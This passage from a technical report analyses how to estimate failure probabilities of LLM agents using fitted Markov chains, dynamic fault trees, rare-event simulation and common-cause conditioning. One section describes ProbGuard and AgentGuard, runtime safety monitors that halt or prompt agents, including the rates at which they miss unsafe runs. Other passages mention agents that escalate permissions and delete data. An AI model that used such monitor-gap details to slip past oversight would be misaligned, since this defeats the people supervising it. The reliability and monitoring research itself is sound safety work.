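| Progress | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Stuck | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

If the agent starts in the progress state, the formula becomes R(d) = 0.607 − 0.55 × 0.8^d − 0.057 × 0.3^d. The agent has a 32.4% chance of succeeding within three steps, a 54.8% chance within ten steps, and a 60.7% chance of eventually succeeding.

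These answers depend on the assumption that the next state depends only on the current one, so TraceToChain tests the chain's fit in two ways. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the number of steps in successful runs with the number the chain predicts, and the chain passes if p > 0.05. The second test uses the Akaike information criterion, which balances fit against the number of parameters, to compare the chain with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two states. The first-order chain passes if the second-order chain doesn't improve the fit enough to justify its extra parameters.

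Both tests are necessary because a chain can predict the timing of success well and still be wrong about how much the next step depends on earlier ones. When the researchers generated 15 sets of runs from a second-order chain, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejected none of them, while the other test rejected all 15.

For the main validation, they generated 400 runs for each of seven agent frameworks, including ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT. For each framework, they fitted a chain to half of the runs and used it to predict the share of the other half that would succeed within each number of steps up to 50. The fitted chains had only five or six intermediate states. The largest error for any framework was 5.3 percentage points, and the median of the seven frameworks' largest errors was 4.8 points.

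The researchers sampled these runs from Markov chains rather than collecting them from real agents. The chains imitate the failure patterns in MAST, a study of why multi-agent systems fail, and the researchers added noise to the runs. The result shows that TraceToChain can recover a Markov chain from noisy data that one generated, but not that real agents behave like Markov chains. The paper leaves raw runs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, and τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, for later work.

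### Learned chains as safety monitors

ProbGuard is a safety monitor that learns its Markov chains from an agent's actual runs. In *PROBGUARD*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) define the chains' states by a few yes-or-no statements about the world. In one example, a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The states record whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed, so there are at most eight of them.

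ProbGuard estimates the transition probabilities from recorded runs. It uses PRISM, a probabilistic model checker like Storm, to calculate the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state onwards. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard halts the agent or prompts it to reconsider. Because the chain is fixed, ProbGuard can calculate the probability for every state in advance and look it up during the run. Even with 32 states, this takes less than 50 milliseconds per decision.

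Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent that ran on GPT-4o mini, learning the chain for each task from 30 runs:

| Response when the chance of staying safe is too low | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
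| Prompt to reconsider | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Halting runs at random would reduce unsafe runs and completed tasks by roughly the same proportion. At a threshold of 0.9, ProbGuard removed 94% of the unsafe runs and 82% of the completions, and at 0.5 it removed 47% and 31%. The chain's probabilities therefore help identify unsafe runs, but they don't separate them cleanly from safe ones. Prompting the agent to reconsider worked better, removing 65% of the unsafe runs and 20% of the completions.

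ProbGuard was also tested on driving software that did not use a language model. At a threshold of 0.3, it gave warnings up to 15.84 seconds before a violation and raised no false alarms on safe runs. Stricter thresholds gave warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but at 0.5 the false-alarm rate was already 75%.

A fault tree needs accurate probabilities because the solver multiplies and adds them, whereas a monitor can be useful with inaccurate ones as long as dangerous states get lower values than harmless ones. Wang and colleagues calculate that estimating the probability of staying safe to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would take between 185 and 1,016 runs in the driving tests, but they used 30 per scenario. Even with enough runs, the guarantee would cover errors from limited data but not from a poor choice of states. Wang and colleagues name the Markov assumption as a main threat to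 their results, because the statements may leave out something in the agent's history that affects its future.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a similar monitor, which learns a Markov decision process while the agent runs and queries it with Storm. The example is RepairAgent, a bug-fixing agent with 14 tools. RepairAgent's harness already moves it through fixed stages, such as understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix, so the designers have in effect supplied the states. An operator can ask for the highest probability of a successful fix or the expected number of cycles until the agent finishes. AgentGuard is a proof of concept with states defined by hand, and Koohestani gives no results on how accurate its predictions are.

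Little other work of this kind exists. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for specifying and verifying agents' behaviour, includes only one study of probabilistic safety, ProbGuard. The survey mentions AgentGuard as work outside its selection.

### Later tests on real runs

In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) studied twelve public datasets, most of them recordings of real agents, including bug-fixing runs by SWE-agent and customer-service runs from τ²-bench. They labelled each step with its kind of action, such as "search" or "edit", and built state machines whose state is the latest action. The machines had between 7 and 43 states.

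They are small because the method creates one state for each kind of action plus a starting state, so the next action in the model depends only on the latest one. This approximates the agents' behaviour well, but not exactly. On five of the datasets, average uncertainty about the next action was 2.44 bits without any history, equivalent to a choice between about 5.4 equally likely actions. Knowing the latest action reduced this to 0.93 bits, or about 1.9 actions, and using a longer history reduced it to 0.73 bits, or about 1.7. Studies of other language model behaviour give similar results. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) mostly favours first-order chains for phases of reasoning, while *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) finds that conversation turns two and three steps back still have some effect.

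Cho and colleagues also found support for the idea that designers control the structure. On τ²-bench, one machine built from the runs of four language models could replay each model's runs. This is weak evidence on its own, since all four models' runs were used to build the machine, but machines built separately for each model also had nearly the same states and shared most of their transitions. The harness, tools and tasks seem to shape the structure more than the base model does.

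Predicting failure was harder than predicting the next action. Cho and colleagues scored failure predictors by the probability that they rank a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. The best predictor scored 0.94 on one set of τ²-bench tasks and about 0.80 on SWE-agent, but it also used information such as error rates and message lengths. Whether the machine could replay a run barely predicted whether the run would fail, scoring about 0.5. They had built the machine from both successful and failed runs, so it can replay nearly all runs of either kind. When they built separate machines from the successful and the failed SWE-agent runs, the two machines had little structure in common, with an overlap of 0.206 on a scale from 0 to 1.

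ATLAS, a method by Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), uses an algorithm to find the states instead of using the latest action as the state. A language model labels an agent's actions and their results, and the algorithm then merges points in the recorded runs that have similar continuations. Two steps with the same label can remain separate states if different things tend to follow them. TraceToChain and ProbGuard can't separate such steps because they treat their labels as the complete state. For an agent that tries to break into test computers, ATLAS produced chains of 57 and 41 states in two scenarios. Both chains are easy to solve, but each is based on 20 runs of at most 20 turns. The larger chain therefore has about seven observations per state, which is very few for estimating rare failures.

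### Combining fitted chains with a fault tree

A chain fitted to whole runs doesn't use the fault tree. It summarises what the agent did, and we can use it to predict the effects of some changes to that behaviour. In the two-state example, if a fallback tool raised the probability of going from stuck back to progress from 0.3 to 0.4, the probability of eventual success would rise, by the formula, from 60.7% to 70.8%. But the chain can't give the probability of a combination of failures that never appears in the data.

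In the example with six basic events, both search tools fail in 0.12% of runs. An engineer who recorded 200 runs would have a 78% chance of never seeing this. A chain fitted to those runs might have no state for it. If the chain had a suitable state but no recorded transition from it to failure, the estimate would come entirely from the one added to each count. With 200 recorded steps from that state and five intermediate states, the estimate would be 1/207, or 0.48%, whatever the true value. The fault tree avoids this problem by calculating the probability of the rare combination from the failure rates of the individual tools, which are much easier to measure.

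The strongest version of the optimistic view would therefore combine the two methods. An engineer would fit a small chain to each subagent and use a dynamic fault tree to specify which combinations of failures bring the system down. If the reviewer and the three identical workers each have a six-state chain, they have 6⁴ = 1,296 joint states, or 336 if the solver merges the workers. Recording whether the reviewer failed first would at most double that number.

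As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a combination for language-model agents. The chains would need a common clock, because one agent may take ten steps while another takes one. If the chains moved in discrete steps, two agents could fail in the same step, so priority-AND gates would need a rule for ties. Most importantly, fitting each subagent's chain separately captures only what happens inside that subagent. The engineer would still have to measure how one subagent's failure changes the others' failure rates, or show that it doesn't.

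## The case that only simulation will work

The pessimistic view is that subagents rarely fail independently, because they share a base model, carry mistakes forward in their context, and use the same tools and memory. An exact solution would then involve one huge Markov chain, and engineers would have to simulate to get a number. Nobody appears to have made this case for dynamic fault trees of agents, but it follows from what researchers say about the risks of agents and what exact solvers require.

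### How the structure could disappear

If the reviewer and the three workers in the example with six basic events all run on one base model, a task that the model misunderstands can mislead all four. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call this monoculture collapse in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They also describe conformity bias, in which agents reinforce each other's errors instead of judging independently. The same weakness can also affect searches, since the base model writes the queries. A single weakness would add little work for an exact solver, since it raises the treewidth by at most one. But a base model could have dozens of weaknesses, each affecting different agents at different steps. Thirty weaknesses, each either relevant to a task or not, have over a billion combinations.

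The second argument is that a mistake can stay in an agent's context and cause a failure much later. A wrong file name from step 3 can have no effect for an hour and then ruin step 50. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about attacks in *LLM agents security duality*, where they argue that persistent context and multi-step tool use can turn a small compromise into the failure of a whole run. If any step can depend on any earlier one, the treewidth grows with the length of the run. Recording which steps went wrong may not be enough, because the wording of a mistake can determine its effect. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that GPT-2 Small, an early language model, has about 10^47 possible outputs of ten tokens (words or pieces of words).

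Shared tools and memory can also link branches that are separate in the diagram. A research agent and a testing agent may write to the same folder and use up the same request quota. If the research agent saves a false note, the testing agent may read it much later. In the example, a single expired login merged the two modules, and a real system could have many such links. The designer may not be able to list them all in advance, because agents choose their tools during the run, and a command line gives access to almost everything on the machine.

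Suppose all this is true of the larger version of the example, which has ten failure modes per agent and 42 basic events in total. The solver can no longer merge an agent's modes into one event, because some of them share causes with another agent's modes. It also can't merge the workers if their tasks or histories differ. That leaves one dynamic module with up to 2^42 combinations of failures. Storing an eight-byte probability for each combination would take about 35 terabytes, even without recording the order of the failures.

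### How to simulate a fault tree

In each run, a simulation draws a random failure time for each basic event and works out from these times whether the top event occurs, so it never has to list the states.

For a component with a constant failure rate λ, the program draws a number r evenly between 0 and 1 and sets the failure time to t = −ln(1 − r)/λ. One simulated run of the six-event tree might look like this:

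| Basic event | Rate | Random number r | Failure time |
|---|---|---|---|
| W1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| W2 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| W3 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 4.84 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| T1 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 10.22 |
| T2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5.75 after T1 fails |

Each gate computes its failure time from those of its inputs. An OR gate takes the earliest time and an AND gate the latest. The two-out-of-three voting gate takes the second earliest, which is 0.81. A priority-AND gate takes the time of its last input if the inputs failed in order, and otherwise never fails. The reviewer failed at 0.30, before the voting gate, so the priority-AND gate fails at 0.81. A cold spare gate adds up the lifetimes of its components, so the tools last until 15.97. The top event therefore occurs at 0.81, before the agent's run ends at time 1, so the program counts this run as a failure.

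Budde, Biagi and colleagues report in *Rare event simulation for non-Markovian repairable fault trees* (2019) that the work of simulating a fault tree grows in proportion to its number of nodes, and that the program doesn't need to store the state space. One tree they simulated has only 42 nodes but about 7 × 10^73 states once it includes repairs and the details of each gate.

Ageing components are no harder to simulate. If the failure time follows a Weibull distribution, whose hazard can rise or fall with age, the formula becomes t = β(−ln(1 − r))^(1/α), where α sets the shape of the distribution and β its time scale. Aslansefat used such draws to check an exact method on a small maintenance model. The exact method gave an availability of 0.9992 and the simulation 0.9989.

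Dependence between components is also easy to include. The program can first draw whether the base model misunderstands the task and, if it does, use higher failure rates for all four agents. It can also go through a run step by step and raise the failure rates of later steps after each mistake.

But the model has to specify everything that affects the outcome. If two spare gates need the same spare, for example, someone has to supply a rule for which gate gets it. An exact solver could calculate the best and worst cases over all possible rules, but a simulation needs one particular rule.

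### How many runs a simulation needs

Let p be the probability of the top event and N the number of independent simulated runs. Each run contributes 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the variance of the estimated probability is p(1 − p)/N. Dividing the standard error by p gives the relative standard error:

√(p(1 − p)/N) / p = √((1 − p)/(pN)) ≈ 1/√(pN) for small p.

Setting this to 0.1 gives N ≈ 100/p. The example's top event has a probability of 0.65%, so about 15,000 runs are enough. An event with a probability of 10^−6 would need 10^8 runs. Budde and colleagues require an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, which takes 1.96² times as many runs, or about 384/p.

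The number of states doesn't appear in these formulas. At an assumed speed of 100,000 simulated runs per second, estimating a probability of 10^−6 takes about 17 minutes and estimating one of 10^−8 takes 28 hours, whether the tree has 19 states or 10^73.

### Reaching rare failures sooner

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and gives each one less weight. Budde and colleagues illustrate it with a coin that lands heads once in 80 flips. A simulation can raise the probability of heads to 1/8 and count each head as a tenth of a head. In 1,000 flips, this raises the expected number of heads from 12.5 to 125. The weighted average stays the same, but its relative standard error falls from 28% to 8%.

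Importance splitting copies promising runs without changing the probabilities. Suppose the rare event is at least three heads in eight flips. If the first flip lands heads, the program might make seven copies of the run, continue each one independently, and count each success as 1/7. In general, the method divides the route to failure into levels and multiplies the probabilities of getting from each level to the next. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes an adaptive version, which sets each level according to how far the current samples have got.

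This can require far fewer runs. For example, an event with a probability of 10^−6 might be reached through three levels, each with a probability of 1/100 once the previous level has been reached. If all runs that reach a level are equally likely to reach the next, about 30,000 partial runs per level give a relative standard error of 10%. That is about 90,000 partial runs in total, compared with 100 million complete runs for the same error.

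Budde and colleagues tested splitting on a system with two overlapping groups of components. In the largest version, the system is down while at least six of nine components in one group and eight of ten in the other are broken, and six components belong to both groups. Because of this overlap, a solver can't treat the groups as separate modules. The components also age, and one repair process serves them all. For each version, the researchers made ten attempts to estimate the share of time the system is down:

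| Share of time down | Time per attempt | Plain simulation: usable intervals (mean width) | Splitting: usable intervals (mean width) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 × 10^−4 | 5 minutes | 10 (1.4 × 10^−4) | 10 (1.2 × 10^−4) |
| 1.9 × 10^−5 | 30 minutes | 10 (9.6 × 10^−6) | 10 (5.1 × 10^−6) |
| 4.7 × 10^−7 | 3 hours | 0 | 5 (1.8 × 10^−7) |

Splitting helped little when failure was fairly common, but in the rarest case it gave an answer and the other method did not.

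Both techniques need some knowledge of the route to failure. In the six-event example, a program that treated every failure as progress would copy runs in which two workers go wrong before the reviewer fails, and the priority-AND gate cannot fail in those runs. Raising the workers' failure rates too far would cause the same problem, because the reviewer would rarely fail first. In *Rare-Event Estimation for Dynamic Fault Trees*, Porotsky (2016) criticises earlier importance-sampling formulas for ignoring the order of events.

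A fault tree can supply much of this knowledge. Budde and colleagues derive their measure of progress from the gates, and this measure falls when the inputs of a priority-AND gate fail in the wrong order. *Adaptive Importance Sampling Based on Fault Tree Analysis* (2024) uses the smallest sets of failures that bring the system down and the smallest sets of working components that keep it up. However, *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) points out that earlier automatic methods are ineffective when a failure is rare because it depends on an unlikely coincidence in time, such as a login expiring between two particular steps.

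The most impressive results come from importance sampling. Budde, Ruijters and Stoelinga, in *The Dynamic Fault Tree Rare Event Simulator*, estimated failure probabilities down to about 10^−30 in seconds, aiming for a 5% error. Running time depended mainly on the length of the shortest path to failure, and hardly at all on how rare the failure was. They warn that their 95% confidence intervals can contain the true value considerably less than 95% of the time.

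The algorithm behind these results may also be a poor fit for agents. *Path-ZVA* (2018) describes it as effective when a system is reliable because its components are reliable, but less effective when the reliability comes from redundancy. Single steps of a language model fail often, so a very reliable agent would probably depend on redundancy in the form of votes, reviews and retries.

### Simulating a model and running the agent

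All these simulations sample from a model of the agent and never run the language model itself. Running the real agent removes the need for a fault tree, but each run takes minutes or hours. At one dollar per run, the 10^8 runs needed to estimate a probability of 10^−6 would cost $100 million.

With a realistic number of runs, the engineer may see no failures. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of N independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. It is about 3/N, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. After 200 runs without a failure, the bound is 1.5%, and lowering it to 10^−6 would take about three million such runs. The runs also have to be independent and resemble the agent's future work. A thousand runs on ten test tasks give much less evidence about new tasks than a thousand runs that each use a different task.

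Researchers have begun to apply rare-event methods directly to language models. Yang and colleagues copy the model and change the copy's weights so that the failure becomes common. They then correct each sample by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the copy. For events with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−7, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used to train the copy. They chose simple events, such as a particular token appearing somewhere in a short output, so that they could calculate the true probabilities separately. They tested two models, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

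This method also requires a rough idea of how the agent might fail. For an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes data, Yang and colleagues suggest steering the copy towards the delete command. If the agent can also fail in a way that this signal doesn't capture, the samples may never include that failure, and the estimate can look stable while being much too low.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, used a form of splitting. At fixed points during generation, their program groups the unfinished texts by how likely they seem to end in the rare event, then copies texts from rare groups and drops some from common ones. In the main test, a small model had a probability of about 1.2 × 10^−5 of writing a toxic story from a given opening. When the program grouped texts at random, 91% of its estimates were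 zero. Grouping them only by a toxicity score was less efficient than plain sampling, probably because it is hard to predict from the first few words of a story how toxic it will become. The best method grouped texts by the model's internal activations at first and by the toxicity score later, and was about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

Applying these methods to a working agent would be harder. Yang and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, and Liu and colleagues' best version needs its internal activations. A company that rents a model through a provider's servers usually has neither. Splitting also requires copying a run partway through, including its files and the state of every service it has used. That is possible in a sealed test environment, but not once the agent has sent an email.

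### Dependence still has to be described

Simulating a fault tree is therefore the only practical way to estimate very small probabilities by sampling, and the estimate is only as good as the failure model. Suppose each of the three workers produces a wrong version in 18.1% of runs. If they fail independently, at least two are wrong in 8.7% of runs. If they always fail together, the figure is 18.1%. Other patterns of dependence give anything from 0% to 27% with the same individual failure rates. A simulation can estimate the result for any one pattern to any desired precision, but it can't show which pattern the real workers follow.

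The pessimistic argument is weaker in its most extreme form, where agent failures have no structure. A complete description of how 42 events depend on one another needs 2^42 − 1 separate probabilities, about 4.4 trillion. Without structure, nobody could measure these probabilities or enter them into a simulator, so simulating the tree would be as hopeless as solving it exactly.

The argument is strongest when dependence is easy to describe but hard to solve exactly. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps, and an error at any step raises the chance of error at every later step by an amount that depends on where the error occurred. Forty starting probabilities and 39 such amounts describe the run, and each simulated run takes only 40 random draws. An exact solver may have to distinguish up to 2^39 histories before the last step, about 550 billion, because each set of earlier errors can raise the chance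 of error by a different total.

Even a tree like this may not have to be solved by simulation alone. *Transient Evaluation of Non-Markovian Models by Stochastic State Classes and Simulation* combines exact analysis with simulation. On the power-supply tree, this method took 41 seconds. It detected probabilities below 10^−14 because the exact analysis, run to a depth of 12 events, already reached some of the failed states.

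## The case for solving exactly once common causes are fixed

On an intermediate view, agents often fail together, but this affects the answer much more than the difficulty of calculating it. If several components depend on one another only through a shared cause, they are independent once the value of that cause is fixed. An analyst can therefore solve the tree once for each value and average the answers, weighted by the probability of each value. This technique is called conditioning.

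Reliability engineers already treat common causes in hardware separately. *Common-Cause Failure Analysis for Dynamic Hierarchical Systems* (Shrestha and Xing, 2007) describes a way to do this for dynamic fault trees that works with both Markov chains and binary decision diagrams. Nobody appears to have applied conditioning to a dynamic fault tree of an AI agent.

*Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024) notes that fault tree analysis normally assumes basic events are independent, so the analyst has to build any dependence into the tree. A functional dependency is enough when a common cause makes components fail outright. In *Fault Trees on a Diet*, for example, Junges, Guck and colleagues model a railway crossing where a disconnected cable disables all four sensors. No single gate can represent the dependence created by a weakness in a shared base model.

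### One cause, two solutions

If the common cause C can take several values c, the probability of the top event is

Pr(top) = Σ Pr(C = c) × Pr(top | C = c).

In the example with six basic events, suppose that all four agents run on one base model, and that 5% of tasks are of a kind that this model misreads. On those tasks, the failure rates of the workers and the reviewer are ten times as high. The search tools are unaffected. (These numbers are invented, like the original rates.)

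| | Ordinary task | Misread task | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks | 95% | 5% | |
| Failure rate of each worker | 0.2 | 2 | |
| Failure rate of the reviewer | 0.1 | 1 | |
| A given worker goes wrong | 18.1% | 86.5% | 21.5% |
| The reviewer fails | 9.5% | 63.2% | 12.2% |
| The agents' module fails | 0.53% | 27.9% | 1.90% |
| Both search tools fail | 0.12% | 0.12% | 0.12% |
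| Top event | 0.65% | 28.0% | 2.0% |

The calculation for misread tasks is the same as before, with the new rates. The second worker goes wrong at a time with density 12(e^(−4t) − e^(−6t)), and the reviewer has already failed by then with probability 1 − e^(−t). Integrating the product from 0 to 1 gives

12 × (0.245421 − 0.198652 − 0.166254 + 0.142727) = 12 × 0.023242 = 0.2789.

Adding the tools gives 0.2789 + (1 − 0.2789) × 0.00121 = 0.2798. The overall probability is therefore 0.05 × 0.2798 + 0.95 × 0.00654 = 0.0202. The 5% of tasks that are misread account for 69% of the failures.

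An analyst who measured each component separately would find that workers go wrong in 21.5% of runs and the reviewer fails in 12.2%. Constant rates of 0.243 and 0.130 reproduce these figures. If the analyst then assumed that the components fail independently, they would calculate a top-event probability of 1.1%, about half the correct value. Solving a six-state chain one more time gives the correct value.

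The analyst has to combine the modules for each kind of task before averaging across tasks. Suppose that misreading a task also leads to bad search queries, which raise the tools' failure rate tenfold. On misread tasks, both tools then fail with probability 9.0%, and the overall probability of the top event is 2.3%. The agents and the tools are no longer independent modules overall, but they are still independent within each kind of task. The probability that both modules fail in the same run is 0.13%. Multiplying their average probabilities would give 0.011%, about a twelfth of that. The error would be serious in a system that fails only when both modules do.

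### Several causes

With k causes, each present or absent, the analyst needs up to 2^k solutions. At one millisecond per solution, 20 causes take about 17 minutes and 30 causes take 12 days. The pessimistic argument that a base model could have dozens of weaknesses is therefore a serious objection to conditioning.

The number of solutions can be much smaller if the causes have some structure. If every task has at most one of 30 weaknesses, the analyst can treat them as a single cause with 31 values, including "no weakness", and 31 solutions are enough. If 15 causes affect only one module and the other 15 affect only another, the analyst can condition within each module, which takes 2 × 2^15 = 65,536 small solutions instead of about a billion.

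Rare causes also reduce the number of combinations the analyst has to solve. If 30 independent causes are each present in 1% of runs, at most three are present in 99.98% of runs. Those runs cover 4,526 combinations. The analyst can solve these and count the remaining 0.02% of runs first as successes and then as failures, which gives a lower and an upper bound on the probability of failure. This doesn't work if each cause is present in 20% of runs, because then six are present on average.

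Much of the computation can be reused for each combination of causes. A binary decision diagram depends only on the logic of the tree, so the analyst can build it once and insert different probabilities. Basgöze and colleagues do something similar for different time limits, storing a vector of probabilities for each event and calculating all the results together. The vector could instead have one entry for each combination of causes. *Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* treats failure rates as parameters, so changing them doesn't require a new tree. The Markov chain also has the same states for ordinary and misread tasks, so the solver has to build it only once.

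However, conditioning doesn't make each solution any easier. If the tree is still one large dynamic module after the analyst fixes the causes, each solution is as hard as solving that module.

### Causes that begin during the run

The calculation above assumed that a task is either misread from the start or not at all. But some causes begin partway through a run, for example when the specification drops out of a context that all the agents share. A solver then has to include the cause in the state of the Markov chain.

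Suppose the misreading can begin at any moment, at a constant rate that gives it a 5% chance of beginning before the run ends. The agents' module had four states in which its outcome was still open and two in which it was settled. Each open state now needs two versions, one before the misreading begins and one after, so the chain has ten states instead of six.

Letting the misreading begin partway through a run also changes the answer. Because all the agents' rates rise tenfold, one unit of time after the misreading begins is equivalent to ten ordinary units. If it begins halfway through, the run is equivalent to 0.5 + 5 = 5.5 ordinary runs, and the agents' module fails with probability 17%. Averaged over all possible starting times, the probability is about 16%, compared with 28% if the misreading is there from the start. The overall probability of the top event is then 1.4%, compared with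 2.0% if the cause is treated as fixed.

One such cause adds little work, but k causes that can each begin independently may multiply the number of states by 2^k. This is worse than solving 2^k small chains, because the solver has to hold all the states in memory at once.

### Modelling each group of dependent events separately

Conditioning works best when one cause affects many components. A different method suits dependence between a few components that are far apart in the tree. If the dependent components are on opposite sides of the tree, the modular method has to turn the whole tree into a single Markov chain.

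Andrews and Tolo's *Dynamic and Dependent Tree Theory (D2T2)* avoids this by putting only the dependent events into the chain. The analyst first sorts the events into dependency groups. Events in the same group depend on one another, directly or through other events, but not on anything outside the group. The analyst then builds a small model of each group and calculates the joint probability of every combination of its events. Finally, a binary decision diagram combines the groups according to the logic of the tree.

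Each path through the diagram to a system failure is a separate way for the system to fail, so the probabilities of the paths can simply be added. Suppose that B and C form one group, D and E form another, and A is independent. A path on which everything except C has failed has probability

Pr(A) × Pr(B and not C) × Pr(D and E).

The second and third factors come from the models of the two groups.

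Andrews and Tolo demonstrate the method on a cooling system with 17 basic events. In one group, two pumps share a load. Each pump fails at a rate of 0.00002 per hour while both are running, but at 0.005 per hour, 250 times as fast, if it carries the load alone. The model of this group has only four states.

Andrews and Tolo report that both pumps are down 0.17% of the time, but this figure doesn't fit their rates. In the long run, the system must enter the state with both pumps down as often as it leaves it, but at 0.17% it would leave about eight times as often. Solving the chain with the published rates gives about 0.02%. With either figure, both pumps are down together several hundred times as often as they would be if they were independent and their individual probabilities of being down were unchanged.

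Two heat exchangers form another group, because engineers replace both when either wears out. One belongs to the main cooling system and the other to the backup, so the modular method would have to put almost the entire tree into one chain. An AI agent could have similar links, for instance if two tools in different branches use the same request quota. A small chain for the two tools would be enough, as long as the gates above them don't depend on the order of failures.

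The method has three limitations. First, it is not always exact. Andrews and Tolo model the heat exchangers as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between states, and solve it by simulation because the failure times are not exponential. Second, the calculation must go through the diagram path by path, which takes longer than the usual node-by-node calculation. Third, a group of n events has up to 2^n joint probabilities, and a weakness in a shared base model could put every agent in the same group.

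Conditioning can break up such a group. Tolo and Andrews (2025), in *Modelling complexity in system safety*, apply it to two fault trees that share two components. The shared components have four possible combinations of working and failed states, and the two trees are independent given any one of them. The analyst can therefore solve the trees separately for each combination, multiply the two results, weight each product by that combination's probability, and add the weighted products.

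Tolo and Andrews also extend the theory to dependence between whole subtrees, such as a backup system that starts only when the main one fails. They solve each subtree at many points in time, use the results to construct a distribution of its failure time, and then treat the subtree as a single component in a dependency group. This would reduce the error caused by replacing the voting gate with a constant-rate basic event in the six-event example. The result is still an approximation, and its accuracy depends on how finely the analyst divides time.

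### Guaranteed bounds from part of the chain

If a chain is too large to build completely, a solver can build part of it and still give a guaranteed range for the failure probability. It gets the upper bound by assuming that every run that leaves the explored part fails, and the lower bound by assuming that none of those runs do. If the range is too wide, the solver explores more states. Hensel and colleagues note that Storm can repeat this until it reaches the desired precision.

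For example, suppose the solver is analyzing the agents' module on an ordinary task and has not yet explored what happens once the reviewer has failed and one worker has gone wrong. Runs reach that state with probability 4.0%, and the module can't fail without passing through it, so the failure probability is between 0% and 4.0%. Exploring that one state gives the exact value of 0.53%.

*Safety Analysis for Vehicle Guidance Systems with Dynamic Fault Trees* reports how much this saves on a large tree. The largest design had 114 basic events and a chain of 5,179,105 states. A result with a relative error of 1% needed 206,410 states, about 4% of the total, and took 12 seconds. Calculating the reliability on the complete chain took 83 seconds, not counting the time to build the chain.

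Unlike a confidence interval from a simulation, these bounds hold with certainty for the given model, apart from rounding errors. But they are narrow only if most runs stay in the explored part. That is usually true of car electronics, where several failures in one trip are very unlikely, but may not be true of agents.

An exact solver might have to distinguish hundreds of billions of histories for the 40-step agent, but a solver could instead explore only the 821 histories with at most two errors. If each step goes wrong with probability 1%, and errors don't affect later steps, only 0.75% of runs fall outside these histories, so the bounds are at most 0.75 percentage points apart. If each step goes wrong with probability 10%, 78% of runs fall outside, and the bounds are nearly useless. Errors that make later errors more likely would move the bounds further apart in both cases.

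### Beta-factor models and a test with three language models

A beta-factor model is a simple way to include a common cause when little is known about it. It attributes a fixed fraction β of a component's failure probability to a shared cause that makes all the copies fail at once, and treats the rest as independent. This requires solving the tree twice, once with the shared cause and once without. The first solution is trivial because every copy has failed.

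The effect depends strongly on how reliable the components are. If each of three workers fails with probability 18.1%, at least two fail in 8.7% of runs when failures are independent and in 9.0% when β is 0.1. If each fails with probability 0.1%, the same β raises the probability that at least two fail from 0.0003% to 0.0102%, a factor of 34. Majority voting among very reliable components therefore gives much less protection than it would if they failed independently.

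Tunctürk and colleagues used a beta-factor model in November 2026 for their three-model system that reads hazard statements. They submitted nine substances ten times each to GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Three of the 270 calls failed because of server errors. No model made a mistake on the two substances with a single hazard statement. The other seven substances, which have several statements each, separated the models clearly:

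| | Failed runs on the seven substances | Estimated failure probability per request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0.05–3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 of 69 | 8.2–12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 33.9–37.7% |
| Majority vote, calculated from the three models | – | 3.6–6.2% |
| Majority vote, estimated from the actual votes | 1 of 70 | 1.2–5.0% |

The estimates assume that 80% of requests concern substances with several statements. The ranges show how the estimates vary with the prior assumptions but exclude sampling error. The calculated vote also assumes that the models fail independently and that the voter fails with probability 0.1%.

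Voting was clearly better than either weaker model alone, but not clearly better than GPT-5-mini alone. The calculated range for the vote lies almost entirely above the range for GPT-5-mini, because the two weaker models can outvote the best one. However, repeated runs on the same substance are not independent evidence. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of runs, the ranges became 0.4–33.5% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8–40.7% for the calculated vote, which overlap too much to tell apart.

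The voter's reliability affected the calculated range more than the common cause did. If the voter has a 5% chance of failing, the range rises to 8.3–10.8%, and voting is no longer clearly better than using Gemini-2.5-Flash alone. Increasing the shared fraction from 0 to 1 left the lower end of the range at 3.6% and raised the upper end only from 6.2% to 7.2%.

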